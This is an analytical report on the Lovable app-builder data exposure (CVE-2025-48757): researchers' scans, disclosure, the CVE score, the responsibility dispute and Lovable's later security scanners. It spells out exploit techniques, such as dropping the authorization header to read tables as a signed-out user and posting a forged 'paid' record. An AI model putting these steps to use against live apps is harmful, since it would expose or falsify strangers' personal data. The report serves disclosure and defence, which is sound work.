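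The descriptions of the result also grew stronger over time. In his email of 21 March, Palmer wrote that he and Low had found "publicly accessible database endpoints", and gave the totals of 303 and 170. In his statement two months later, he described them as endpoints with inadequate row-level security. Albergotti then reported that all 170 apps let anyone read information about their users. A harmless list of products could fit Palmer's first description but not Albergotti's. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the endpoint for Lovable's showcase lacked row-level security, but a list of apps looking for users is largely public anyway.

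Whatever the right count is, it can't simply be extended to other Lovable apps, because the makers of the scanned apps had chosen to enter them in the showcase, some perhaps for a prize. When the showcase opened, Lovable promised 1,000 credits each to the five people with the most upvotes by 10 February, according to *Lovable Launched*, a hunted.space page that tracks the Product Hunt listing. Stephane (2025) reported in *Announcing $15m added funding to build the last piece of software* that more than 1.2 million apps had been built with Lovable, with 25,000 new projects every day. The scan covered about 0.14% of the 1.2 million.

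The sample is unrepresentative because showcase apps differ from other Lovable apps. Its small size matters little, since a random sample of 1,645 apps would have had a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points either way. It is hard to tell whether using showcase apps made the figure too high or too low. Palmer presumed that they were relatively polished, which would suggest that the average app was worse. But many of the 1.2 million apps were probably experiments that never held anyone's data, and an app whose maker is looking for users is more likely to have sign-in and a table of customers. *Vibe Break Chapter IV*, a post on the desplega.ai blog, is wrong to present the result as a flaw affecting "10% of all Lovable apps".

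I'd treat 10.3% as a rough measure of how often a quick, shallow search of the showcase turned up something that looked open.

 

### A second engineer, on 14 April

For at least some of these apps, there is less doubt that the data was private, because another engineer soon found information that no owner would have wanted to publish. On 14 April 2025, Daniel Asaria announced on X that he had hacked several of the "top launched" sites in 47 minutes. According to Tangermann's article for the news site Futurism, *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"*, he had extracted personal debt amounts, home addresses, API keys and what he called "spicy prompts". Asaria posted a screenshot of one such prompt, which Albergotti describes as a user's request to a Lovable-built app for a picture of a woman.

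Palmer identifies Asaria as an engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir who had discovered the same vulnerability independently. *Vibe Break Chapter IV* reproduces a longer version of Asaria's post, in which he described himself as a curious developer with 15 lines of Python.

His post is better evidence of how severe the exposure was than of how widespread it was. He did not say how many sites he had tried, so there is no success rate to compare with the 10.3%. He also picked his targets from the same showcase, so his results add nothing about Lovable apps elsewhere. But the data he found included debts and home addresses, which are clearly more sensitive than product listings. The date also matters because he posted more than three weeks after Palmer emailed Lovable.

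Palmer cited Asaria's post as evidence that people were actively exploiting the flaw. This is true in that Asaria had used it to take real data from live apps. But he wrote that he had reported what he found, and he called the episode a wake-up call, not a breach. Neither his post nor the March scan shows whether anyone with worse intentions had exploited the flaw before him.

### Linkable again, on 24 May

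Palmer went back to Linkable on 24 May. By then the site took payments through Stripe, and a Lovable employee was maintaining it. The data was now at a different endpoint, `/rest/v1/website_generation`.

When Palmer sent a request as a signed-in user, row-level security appeared to be working. He then removed the authorization header, which carries the sign-in token, and sent the request again. This time it ran under the anon role, and he could read every row.

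This fault must have been different from the one he found in March, because if row-level security had still been missing, the signed-in request would have returned everything too. Someone had apparently switched it on and restricted signed-in users but left signed-out visitors unrestricted. A loose policy for the anon role or an inverted check such as `auth.uid() is null` would produce this result. Palmer did not publish the site's policies, so the exact cause can't be determined.

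The `created_by` column is empty in all three records he published, possibly because Linkable let people order a website without an account. If it did, a policy meant to show them their own orders could have exposed everyone's, as with the guest bookings.

Palmer also tested whether he could write to the table, which the March scan had not done. He sent a POST request, the kind that adds a row, with his own email address, his LinkedIn profile and the value `"payment_status": "paid"`. The database stored the new row. He had not paid through Stripe, but his order now looked the same as one from a customer who had.

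Palmer describes this as bypassing the Stripe integration. His test showed that a stranger could create a false payment record on one site, Linkable, but he does not report whether Linkable then built him a website. In his advisory, he says only that attackers could write to "some of these projects" and gives no number.

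## The disclosure, the CVE record and the dispute over responsibility

According to Palmer, Lovable replied to the scan results only to confirm that it had received his email. He published his findings 69 days after sending that email, and the flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that its customers accept responsibility for the data in their apps.

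### From the first email to publication

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Palmer reports the Linkable problem on X, and Lovable denies it |
| 21 March | Palmer emails Lovable the results of the scan |
| 24 March | Lovable confirms receipt |
| 14 April | Asaria posts his own findings; Replit sends a second notice with a 45-day deadline |
| 24 April | Lovable releases Lovable 2.0, which includes a security scan |
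| 24 May | Palmer tests Linkable again and adds a false payment record |
| 29 May | Palmer publishes |

In the first email, Palmer asked Lovable when it expected to investigate. He suggested that the problem arose because many users did not understand row-level security, and Lovable's integration produced insecure requests when they connected a Supabase project without setting it up properly.

The second notice was a formal letter to Lovable and Supabase, following the practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor first and goes public after a fixed period. Palmer removed the contact person's name from the copy he published, but the organization given is Replit, so by then a competitor of Lovable was formally reporting the flaw. Replit set the 45-day deadline in the letter, citing a guide from CERT, a US center that coordinates such reports. Albergotti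 mistakenly attributes the deadline to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of software flaws. The letter gave 28 May as the publication date, and Palmer published a day later.

He wrote that he did so because Lovable had offered "no meaningful remediation or user notification". Repairing the apps within 45 days would have been hard because the faults were in many separate databases, but warning the owners would have been much easier. Lovable presumably had its customers' email addresses, and it could have checked every app in its showcase by running the single-site script that came with the April letter on each one.

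### What Lovable told the public

Lovable's first position, on 20 March, was that there was no issue. In an April thread on X, it told users that a website built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", as Albergotti reports. In the same thread, Lovable acknowledged that a badly configured Supabase database could expose data and recommended a "human security review" for sensitive data. It ended by promising to help people keep their apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security". Someone running a booking site would have had to decide whether customers' phone numbers were sensitive and, if so, find a person able to review the database.

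After Palmer published, Lovable was more modest in a statement quoted by Tangermann, saying it was "significantly better at building secure apps than a few months ago" but "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had written that Lovable made it "too easy to expose private data". Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, replied that Replit had started a decade earlier, had fallen behind a small European competitor in both usage and security, and was now bashing it. He also posted a picture of two men laying bricks badly, with a caption that ended "We can always fix it later."

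By February 2026, Lovable was emphasizing what the user had failed to do. Khan had reported the education app with the backwards access check through Lovable's support channel, and the company closed his ticket without responding, according to The Next Web. Lovable's security chief, Igor Andriushchenko, then told The Register that every project gets a free security scan before publication. He said that users decide whether to follow the scan's recommendations and that this user had not, as *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* recounts.

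### Reading the CVE record

A CVE record gives a vulnerability a number so that people discussing or repairing it know they mean the same flaw. Companies use the numbers to check whether they run an affected version of a product and need to update it. MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue, reserved the number for this case on 25 May 2025, the day after Palmer's test at Linkable.

The CVE record describes an "insufficient database Row-Level Security policy in Lovable through 2025-04-15" that lets remote attackers read or write to "arbitrary database tables of generated sites" without signing in. Several parts of this description fit the case poorly.

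Each customer's row-level security policy, if one existed, was in their Supabase database, not in Lovable. The CVE record lists only Lovable, not Supabase, as an affected product.

The CVE record gives a date, 15 April, where a version number would normally go. "Through version 2.3" usually implies that version 2.4 contains a fix, but Lovable is not known to have fixed anything on that date, and Linkable was still open in late May. The date is one day after Replit's second notice, so it probably marks when the finders last checked. The record lists the status of anything later as "unknown".

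The CVE record's phrase "arbitrary database tables" is too broad. A stranger could reach only the tables that lacked a sound policy and, according to Palmer's own advisory, could write data in only some of the projects.

MITRE classified the weakness as CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization", from a standard list of software weaknesses. That class covers software that checks a user's permissions incorrectly, as with a `using (true)` policy or an inverted condition. If row-level security is off, the database doesn't check permissions on rows at all, and the class for missing authorization would fit better. Replit's letter had proposed three other classes. One of them, for assigning the wrong permissions to an important resource, covers both situations reasonably well.

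The record also has two tags. "Exclusively hosted service" is for flaws in software that runs only on the provider's own machines, so customers have nothing to install. That description fits Lovable's app builder but not the databases, where the customer has to change something. "Disputed" means that a party disagrees that the issue is a vulnerability in its product, and MITRE doesn't decide who is right.

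According to a note in the CVE record, Lovable objects because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The note contains no denial that strangers could read the tables, and the phrase "a responsibility" is compatible with Lovable having one too. Lovable probably objected after the record was published, since the Spanish translation of the description lacks the note. MITRE last updated the record on 21 August 2025, so the note dates from then or earlier.

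### Where the score of 9.3 comes from

In the CVE record, MITRE rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) includes no assessment by NVD itself. The rating uses version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an assessor picks a value for each of eight properties and a formula combines them into a score.

MITRE gave the vulnerability the worst possible value on all four measures of how easy it is to exploit. An attacker can work over the internet, needs no special conditions or account, and doesn't have to trick anyone into clicking. It rated the loss of confidentiality high and unauthorized changes to data low, with no loss of service.

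```
Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85      = 3.887
Combined harm  = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568
```

The last property, "scope", depends on whether the harm spreads beyond the part of the system that has the flaw. If it reaches a separate system under someone else's control, the scope is "changed", and a different formula gives a higher score. CVSS always rounds scores up to one decimal place.

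```
Scope unchanged: 6.42 × 0.6568 + 3.887 = 8.104  → 8.2

Scope changed:   impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029)
                          − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717
                 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29  → 9.3
```

MITRE chose "changed", which makes sense if the flaw is in Lovable and the damage is in a customer's database on Supabase's machines. But the missing rule belonged in that database. If the database is the flawed component, the flaw and the damage are in the same place, and the score falls to 8.2, which is high but not critical. The score therefore depends partly on the question Lovable disputes, since a flaw in the customer's database is easier to describe as the customer's problem.

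In its April letter, Replit rated changes to data as "none" because the finders had only read data at that point. A rating of "low" is difficult to reconcile with a description in which attackers can write to arbitrary tables.

| Unauthorized changes to data | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8.6 (Replit's letter, April) |
| Low | 8.2 | 9.3 (the CVE record) |
| High | 9.1 | 10.0 |

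None of these numbers depends on how many apps had the flaw or what data they stored, so an exposed table of home addresses gets the same 9.3 as a list of beta testers' nicknames.

### Whether a CVE suits this kind of fault

Replit's letter makes the case for a CVE more clearly than the CVE record does. The letter's title refers to "default missing / insufficient" policies, and its text explains that generated projects may have lax rules unless the user asks for stricter ones. This is one flaw in one product, because Lovable's app builder wrote unsafe tables when the user specified nothing, and Lovable could change what it wrote. The record's published description omits the word "default" and describes only the resulting open table, which makes the flaw sound like thousands of separate mistakes.

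Such a change would protect new apps but leave existing databases as they were. If Lovable had been able to switch on row-level security in every connected database, customers like Ana would have seen a blank page wherever a table had no policy. Each app needed policies that matched its own purpose, so a single patch could not supply them.

The CVE record is also little help to owners trying to find out whether their sites are affected. A company can usually search its computers for an affected version of a program, but a booking site generated by Lovable has no version of Lovable installed on it. Its owner has to test the site's tables to learn whether they are open.

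Forecasts of attacks may suit this flaw just as poorly. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, put this one at 0.8% on 4 October 2026. The model is trained partly on attacks that security sensors detect. A request for every row in one small app's table looks like normal traffic, so the sensors would probably miss it. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that attackers could automate the exploit and that a working demonstration was public, but it did not record active attacks, despite Asaria's post.

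The CVE number has been a useful way to refer to the issue. In September 2026, the news site Infobae used it to connect a new study of open Supabase databases with the March 2025 discovery, even though the site called Palmer "Matt Turner".

### What a novice can be expected to check

Masad told Albergotti that novice developers can't be expected to "audit low-level security configs", and that tools that make it easy to launch an app should make it hard to expose data by accident. Palmer likewise argued that app builders should be secure by default, rather than leaving security entirely to users or blaming them for what they don't know.

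Both men worked for a company that sells a competing app builder and stood to gain if customers came to see Lovable as unsafe, so there is reason to be careful with their judgments about Lovable's conduct. This conflict of interest matters less for the basic finding, since Asaria, who worked elsewhere, found private data in apps from the same showcase.

Replit now assigns much of the same work to its own customers. Its *Shared responsibility model* says that customers own the code its agent generates and are responsible for it. It says they should read this code, "especially around authentication", and that they alone are responsible for access control because it depends on context only they have. In effect, Replit is asking novices to do the kind of audit that Masad considered unreasonable.

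Masad defended that position in May 2026, when the Israeli security firm Red Access reported sensitive data in publicly reachable apps made with Replit, Lovable and two other services. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), he called it "expected behavior" that public apps are accessible on the internet, and said users could change the setting with one click. He also complained that Red Access had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press. Lovable said the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details it could act on.

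Masad's two positions are partly compatible. A novice can understand a switch labeled "public" or "private" but can't be expected to understand a policy written in SQL. Still, the argument that a tool should prevent accidental exposure also applies to the switch. Red Access found that some of the services made apps public by default, though Axios does not specify which.

Replit's point about context is also the best argument for Lovable's position. Lovable's model can't determine who may see a sports club's bookings without instructions. But it can block access to the table until the owner has decided. It also took no special knowledge of a business to see that strangers shouldn't read customers' debts and home addresses, which Asaria found within 47 minutes.

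### Whether the design or the promise was at fault

Stamos objected that browsers should not query databases directly. His objection would shift much of the responsibility to whoever chose the design. Lovable, not its users, chose it by adopting Supabase, whose product is built to work this way. Palmer partly agreed, and listed separating the browser from the server among the patterns that would have given better protection.

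However, a server alone would not have solved the problem, because a model can omit a check in server code as easily as it can omit a policy. Stamos's argument is stronger as a point about how much a single omission exposes. He also thought beginners had little room for error. He told Albergotti that attackers and defenders learned together in the 1990s, whereas now "you've got vibe coders going up against hardened North Koreans."

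Albergotti blamed Lovable less for the flaw than for what it told its customers. He thought the company could reasonably have said that it was not responsible for the security of their apps, since online services have traditionally been liable for such failures, not the makers of the tools used to build them. In his view, Lovable's mistake was to promise security while leaving customers to provide it. Lovable did both in the April thread, which supports his criticism.

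He also proposed treating generated apps as a new category of software that runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage an app can do. Anyone who took an app out of the sandbox to start a business would bear the consequences. Albergotti conceded that this would make the apps less useful. He also noted that Replit was pursuing a similar approach, which gave the company another commercial reason to criticize Lovable.

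The sandbox would make it clear who is liable, but it might not have protected Linkable's users. Linkable had to be on the public web and store email addresses to work. A sandbox that allowed both would also have needed to control who could read the stored rows, which row-level security was supposed to do. If the sandbox allowed neither, the owner would have had to take Linkable out of it to launch, and the table would still have lacked the same access rule.

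### Supabase's reply, and Lovable's in 2026

Supabase responded in September 2026, after the security firm UpGuard reported thousands of openly readable Supabase databases. Bil Harmer, Supabase's chief information security officer, told the technology news site TechCrunch that its projects are secure by default. He said Supabase shares responsibility for security with its customers, since it provides safe default settings and tools while customers control how they configure their projects. Infobae, which relays his remarks, adds that he had not had access to UpGuard's research. UpGuard disputed that projects are secure by default, at least for tables that AI assistants create programmatically.

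Cloud providers have long taken responsibility for securing the machines and left customers to secure the settings. This works tolerably well if the customer employs someone who understands the settings. Lovable adds a third party. The app's owner holds the Supabase account and Lovable's model writes the access rules, but under Supabase's two-way division the owner is responsible for those rules.

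The division of responsibility became less favorable to Lovable when it began to offer Lovable Cloud, a built-in database and sign-in service. According to Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2025), this service ran on Supabase. For apps that use it, Lovable provides the database and Supabase is its supplier, so it is harder for Lovable to argue that the configuration is a matter between its customers and Supabase.

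Yet Lovable has since given a similar answer. After the German security firm Crissy Field found personal data in thousands of Lovable apps, Lovable replied that this was a known, industry-wide problem with configuring Supabase, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. UpGuard's findings suggest that the problem does extend beyond Lovable, but each company may still have a duty to prevent it in its own product. Lovable's description of the problem as "known" also counts against the company, because it had known about the problem since March 2025.

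Crissy Field's conclusion partly supported each side. Crissy Field faulted many Lovable apps for leaving highly sensitive data unprotected, but said that even with an easy development platform, an expert still needs to review access permissions before an app handles confidential data. Many people choose Lovable to avoid paying for an expert.

### What customers agree to

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 28 August, make customers responsible for the apps they build and "solely responsible" for reviewing what the AI produces, which they should not rely on without independent testing. Lovable does not guarantee that its service is secure. On standard plans, customers may not enter health records covered by US privacy law, payment card data, government identifiers or similar sensitive data. A customer who does so anyway bears the risk and must compensate Lovable for any resulting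 claims.

The passport records that Crissy Field found seem to fall under this ban. The list does not include names, phone numbers or home addresses, so an ordinary booking site can comply with the terms and still hold plenty of data that its users would not want strangers to read.

The June 2026 version of Lovable's terms limited the company's total liability, as far as the law allows, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, which is nothing for someone on the free plan. It also required customers to bring disputes individually in Delaware and give up the right to join a class action. The October 2025 version had the same limit on liability and the same "solely responsible" wording.

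These terms bind Lovable's customers, but Ana, Ben and Carla are customers of the booking site and never agreed to them. Lovable's note on the CVE record has the same problem. Even if every app owner accepts responsibility, the people whose data leaked never agreed to that, and most of them probably don't know which tool built the site.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the owner of a booking site is normally the "controller", who decides why and how to use the customers' data and has the main legal duties toward them. A company that handles the data on the owner's behalf is a "processor". Article 32 requires both to keep the data reasonably secure, and a contract between them can't cancel that duty. Article 82 lets a person who has suffered harm claim compensation from either, although a processor is liable only if it broke its own obligations or went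 against the controller's instructions.

Lovable's role under these rules may depend on where the data is stored. In early 2025, customers usually stored it in their own Supabase accounts, so Lovable could argue that it only supplied a tool. For large companies, Lovable's *Product Terms* (2026) now provide that Lovable processes personal data on the customer's behalf, which is a processor's role. A regulator would then have to decide whether adequate security includes the access rules that Lovable's model writes, or only the machines and accounts that Lovable runs.

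It is unclear whether any regulator or court has taken up that question. Albergotti, Axios, Infobae and Cybernews mention no fine, order or lawsuit over the exposures, but data protection authorities can investigate for a long time before they announce anything. Sweden's authority would probably lead a European case, since Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement* gives a Stockholm address for the company. CISA and Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, have published catalogue entries on the flaw, but these impose no obligations on Lovable.

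## Lovable's security scans: what they check and what they miss

In February 2026, Andriushchenko defended Lovable over the education app by pointing to the free security scan that every project gets before publication. Lovable had released its first scan ten months earlier, about five weeks after Palmer's first email, and has rebuilt it several times since. Whether an owner can fairly be blamed for ignoring a scan depends on what the scan could find.

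### The first scan, April 2025

Lovable (2025) announced the Security Scan on 24 April as part of Lovable 2.0. Users saw it when they clicked "publish", but only if they had connected the app to Supabase. In the announcement, Lovable promised more security work in the coming months but didn't explain what the scan looked for.

A month later, Palmer wrote that the scan "merely checks for the existence of any RLS policy", not whether the policy was correct or suited the app. He thought this gave owners a false sense of security. On the booking site, such a check would flag the bookings table if it had no policy. Once someone added a policy with the condition `using (true)`, the warning would disappear, but a stranger could still read every phone number.

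Palmer's example was Linkable. In May, its table had some kind of working rule for signed-in users but none that stopped signed-out visitors, so a scan that only checked whether a rule existed would probably have passed it. Palmer doesn't report whether the site's maintainer ever ran the scan or what it found.

Even an existence check can test either whether policies exist or whether row-level security is on. A check that looks only for policies will pass a table that has good policies but has row-level security off. Palmer described a check for policies in his statement, but he wrote in his advisory that Lovable's publish feature notifies users if row-level security isn't enabled on all their tables. He listed this notification among the workarounds, so he evidently thought it had some value. It is unknown how many of the 170 apps it would have flagged, because Palmer didn't separate missing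 rules from wrong ones.

Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), published on 9 June, explains that the scan was Supabase's Security Advisor, a set of automatic database checks, built into Lovable. Lovable said it helped guard against overly broad policies as well as missing ones, a more generous description than Palmer's. But Lovable conceded in the same post that "sometimes incorrect database security setups slip through".

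### A model reads the app, June 2025

Lovable added a Security Reviewer to catch what the existing checks missed. It used a language model to read the whole app and suggest fixes, and users started it from the publish dialog. It could look for problems that no database check would find, such as an edge function that anyone could call or a secret key written into the app's code.

Lovable wrote that the reviewer understood how each app was supposed to work. A model can only infer this from the evidence it has, and much of that evidence is code that may contain the mistake. For example, the name of the policy "Visitors can see taken appointments" suggests that somebody wanted visitors to read the table. But the table also holds email addresses and phone numbers, which visitors don't need in order to see which times are free. A careful reviewer would notice this, but a less careful one would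 take the policy as a sign of what the owner wanted.

In the same post, Lovable reported blocking about 1,200 private API keys a day that would otherwise have gone into apps' code. This doesn't protect keys stored in open tables, where Palmer found some.

Security Checker 2.0 followed in August. It automatically scanned projects for exposed secrets and misconfigurations and notified their owners, according to *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025). Andriushchenko also announced that Lovable had met two security standards for companies, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These standards concern how Lovable protects the data it holds, and certification doesn't involve checking the row-level security policies in its customers' apps.

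### A faster scan at publishing, 2026

By the spring of 2026, a workspace (the shared account that holds a person's or team's projects) could require a scan of several minutes before an app's first publication. On 1 June, Lovable (2026) replaced it with a basic scan that took 10 to 15 seconds and ran automatically whenever someone published. The new scan checked the database's structure and access rules and returned a pass, warnings or critical issues.

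The basic scan was fast partly because it didn't analyze the app's code for logic flaws. An optional deep scan did that in two to four minutes, and Lovable recommended it before a public launch or when an app handled sensitive data. Lovable considered the basic scan "the security coverage that matters most" for many projects, especially new ones.

The same update added automatic fixes, which users had to switch on. The scan flags a fault when the owner first publishes the app, and Lovable's coding agent repairs it after the app goes live, while working on the owner's next requests. An owner who makes no further requests gets no automatic fix.

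Lovable told people building alone that they didn't need to know what row-level security policies were or how to audit a database. But in its documentation, as of December 2026, Lovable reminds users that they are still responsible for their app's security and suggests a professional review if the app handles sensitive data.

### The checks in December 2026

The present system has automatic checks and advanced checks. The documentation of November 2026 called similar features the Quick scan and the Deep scan.

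| | Automatic checks | Advanced checks |
|---|---|---|
| What they read | The database's access rules and settings, the list of outside software packages, and any access the app gives to AI assistants | All of the app's code |
| What they look for | Tables without row-level security, rules that let everyone in, packages with known flaws, assistant access without sign-in | Faults in sign-in, permissions, private data, secret keys, user input, app actions and payments |
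| When they run | When someone opens the publish dialog, or on request | On request, or on a schedule for Enterprise customers |
| Duration | Seconds | Usually 3 to 13 minutes, at most 15 |
| Automatic fixes | For some findings | None |

The durations come from the November documentation. Running the advanced checks also reruns any automatic checks that are out of date. Lovable starts the advanced checks by itself only for apps that let AI assistants in without sign-in.

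The automatic checks now go beyond what Palmer criticized. They look for "a rule that lets everyone in", which requires reading the content of a policy, so they should flag the plain `using (true)` policy on bookings. The advanced checks go further and compare the server code with the database's ownership rules. They also check whether an action meant for administrators tests the user's role, or only that the user has signed in.

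Lovable runs the database checks when someone opens the publish dialog, but a change to the database can take effect before then. When an app uses the owner's own Supabase project, Lovable runs new SQL as soon as the owner approves it in the chat. An owner whose app uses Lovable's built-in database can now try a change in a draft, a separate copy of the project. Lovable applies the change to the live database when the owner accepts the draft, before they publish. If the booking site is already online, a loose policy could expose the phone numbers before the next check. Lovable rechecks packages whenever the package list changes, but the documentation describes no similar trigger for policies.

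An app that nobody republishes may never get a database check. Administrators on the Business and Enterprise plans have a page that shows which projects have never had one. On the cheaper plans, the owner of an app from the March 2025 showcase would have to return to the project and start a check.

### Labels, fixes and ignored findings

According to its November documentation, Lovable labels each finding "Critical" (needs immediate attention), "Warning" (something to review and fix if necessary), or "Info" (a suggestion). Automatic fixes are for critical database findings, such as common row-level security mistakes, so at least some open tables get the "Critical" label.

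The Deep scan reduces some critical findings to warnings if the owner limits the app to their own workspace and people must sign in to reach the faulty code. If the owner later opens the app to the public, those findings stay labeled as warnings until the owner runs the scan again.

An owner can ask Lovable to fix one finding, a selection or all of them. Each request counts as one fix, however many findings it covers. Every account has 10 free fixes, and each becomes available again 24 hours after it is used. Attempts to repair build errors draw on the same 10, so an owner who has repeatedly tried to repair a broken app may have none left. Once the free fixes run out, further fixes cost credits, the units in which Lovable charges for its work. Automatic fixes always cost credits, because Lovable makes them as part of an ordinary request. It considers up to three of the latest findings each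 time.

The checks are free, and owners pay nothing to ignore a finding or to publish with it unresolved. Fixing it costs money, though I doubt the price deters many owners.

To fix an open bookings table, the model has to switch on row-level security and write a policy based on who should see which bookings. Lovable limits automatic fixes to changes it considers safe, and tells users to review and test every change. An owner who can't read SQL can only test whether "My bookings" still works, and it can work while the table is still open.

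To ignore a finding, the owner has to say that the behavior is intended, that they accept the risk or that the finding is wrong, or give a reason of their own. Lovable records who ignored it, when and why. The finding then no longer counts as an open problem, and "Try to fix all" skips it. On the Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator reviewing an app can ignore all its open findings at once.

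### Who can publish anyway

By default, an owner can publish an app with critical findings. Lovable's *What happens if I publish with critical findings?* advises against this and suggests that anyone who must do so document the findings and plan how to deal with them.

The publish dialog shows the result of the checks on one line. Since November 2026, an owner who clicks "Publish" with unresolved critical findings sees a second dialog, which offers to fix them but lets the owner publish anyway. The second dialog appears only if the app uses Lovable's built-in backend. If the app is connected to the owner's own Supabase project, like the ones Palmer and Low scanned, the owner sees only the line in the first dialog.

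A workspace's owners and administrators can also block publication while critical findings are unresolved. Lovable enables this setting by default only in new Enterprise workspaces, so elsewhere someone has to find it and turn it on. An administrator can use it to stop a careless colleague from publishing, but a person working alone can switch it off again.

At first, the block also didn't cover apps published from the project chat, from Slack or through Lovable's API. The company extended it to these in November 2026, according to its changelog. Deep scan findings now count towards the block too, although Lovable had said in June that running a deep scan would never block publishing. But the advanced checks can block an app only if someone has run them, so a booking site with an unprotected server function could pass the automatic checks and go online even in a workspace with the strictest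 setting.

### Four ways to check the bookings table

Lovable's security scans use several methods, each of which detects only certain kinds of mistake. Considering each method separately helps show which faults that can expose bookings it catches or misses.

An existence check tests whether row-level security is on, or whether the table has any policy. A rule check compares the table's policies with a list of known mistakes. Both are fast and return the same result every time for the same table.

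In a code review, a model reads the app's SQL, server functions and pages, and checks whether they are consistent with each other. It can trace a customer's request from the page to the database, which a scan for known mistakes can't do. Its results may vary from one run to the next.

A live test sends real requests to the running app. For the booking site, a tester would create accounts for Ana and Ben, make a booking with each, and then send requests that the app's own pages never send:

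```
Who         Request                                        Safe result
Signed out  GET   /rest/v1/bookings?select=*               no rows
Ana         GET   /rest/v1/bookings?select=*               Ana's row only
Ana         PATCH /rest/v1/bookings?id=eq.2  new phone     Ben's row unchanged
Ana         PATCH /rest/v1/bookings?id=eq.1  paid = true   Ana's row unchanged
```

A PATCH request changes an existing row. Ben's booking has to exist, because an empty table would pass every check. Testing while signed out matters as much as testing with a second account, because only a signed-out request revealed the fault at Linkable in May.

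The table below shows which faults each method should catch. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferred from how the method works. The others are based on what Lovable or Palmer has written about which kinds of fault each check covers. Nobody has published a test of how reliably Lovable's checks find these faults.

| Fault | Existence check | Rule check | Code review by a model | Live test with two accounts |
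|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| `using (true)` for all roles and operations | No | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| Loose read policy for signed-out visitors | No | Yes, if the condition is plainly `true`* | Probably* | Only with a signed-out request* |
| Inverted policy (`auth.uid() is null`) | No | Only if the pattern is on its list* | Probably* | Only with a signed-out request* |
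| Update policy that covers `paid` | No* | Probably not* | Possibly* | Only if the tester tries to change `paid`* |
| Server function with no check on the caller | No* | No* | Yes | Only if the tester calls the function* |

The rule check works well when a mistake has a recognizable form, but it misses the policy that exposes guest bookings to every signed-out visitor. That policy has a real condition, that `user_id` must be empty, so it doesn't look like a rule that lets everyone in.

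The problem with the `paid` column is even harder to detect. The update policy correctly limits Ana to her own row, so finding the flaw requires knowing that a customer shouldn't decide whether she has paid. A model may well infer this from the column's name, but it would have more trouble with a column called `status`, which could hold a note that Ana may edit or a decision that only the business may make.

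Of the four methods, only code review by a model covers server functions without someone first having to find and call each function's address. Its effectiveness in practice is less certain. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, asking a coding agent to review its changes barely helped, while general security instructions cut the rate of returning flaws by more than half. Lovable's advanced checks are closer to the security instructions because they are a separate review devoted to security, but Deng and colleagues didn't test them.

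Live testing gives the strongest evidence of a fault because it can show the fault directly, for example by reading one user's phone number from another user's account. Lovable offers this kind of test through the security company Aikido, whose AI agents attack the running app and try to break its sign-in, permissions and data interface. The test is available on every Lovable plan, but Aikido charges for it separately. Lovable says an attacker could exploit every fault these tests report. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the app is secure, because the agents may not have tried the right request.

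Lovable already has most of what it would need to run a simple test of whether one customer can read or change another's data. Its agent can sign in to an app that uses the built-in backend, create a test user with the owner's approval, and check the pages behind the login. Drafts now have their own database with example data, so a test could try to change a booking without touching a real one. But Lovable describes the agent's browser testing as a way to confirm that pages work, and doesn't mention using it to request one customer's data while signed in as another.

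### What a scanner can't know

Suppose the booking site also sells hair products, and the database has a `products` table with this policy:

```sql
create policy "Anyone can read"
on products for select
using ( true );
```

The same policy on bookings would be a serious leak. The two policies differ only in the table name, so which table the owner meant to be public can't be determined from the condition. A rule check that flags both will raise a false alarm about the products, and one that ignores both will miss the leak.

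A scanner can use column names to estimate whether a table should be private. A table with `email` and `phone` columns is more likely to be private than one with `price`. Lovable offers a similar check to Enterprise customers, who can scan their databases for personal data and block publication if the scan finds any. But some personal data is meant to be public. A clinic may want to publish its doctors' names and work numbers while hiding its patients' names and numbers, and the two tables can have identical columns.

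A live test has the same limitation. The "safe result" column in the test above is based on knowledge of how a booking site should work. A tester without that knowledge can confirm that every row of a table is readable, but can't tell whether it should be.

False alarms can lead owners to ignore real problems. An owner who correctly dismisses a critical finding about the products table, because the access is intended, may also dismiss a real one about bookings.

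In May 2026 Lovable introduced "security memory" to supply the missing intent. It is a document attached to each project, which the scanner reads before a scan. The owner can use it to describe who may see what, and which risks they have already accepted. For the booking site, it might contain:

```
Anyone may read the products table.
Customers may see only their own bookings.
Visitors may see which times are taken, but not who booked them.
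Customers may not change whether a booking is paid.
```

With these four lines, a model reviewing the app could accept the policy on products and reject the same policy on bookings. It would also have a reason to flag the policy that lets visitors see the taken appointments and the one that lets Ana edit `paid`. Lovable says its coding agent also refers to the document, so a clear description might help prevent mistakes as well as find them.

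Someone has to write the entries in security memory, and an owner who left a rule out of the original request because it seemed too obvious may leave it out there for the same reason.

When an owner accepts a risk, the scanner can add that to the document so that later scans don't raise the same finding. This spares the owner of the products table a pointless warning each time. But if the owner of the bookings table clicks "This is intended" to dismiss a warning they don't understand, the document may record their mistake as a decision, and later scans could then pass over the open table.

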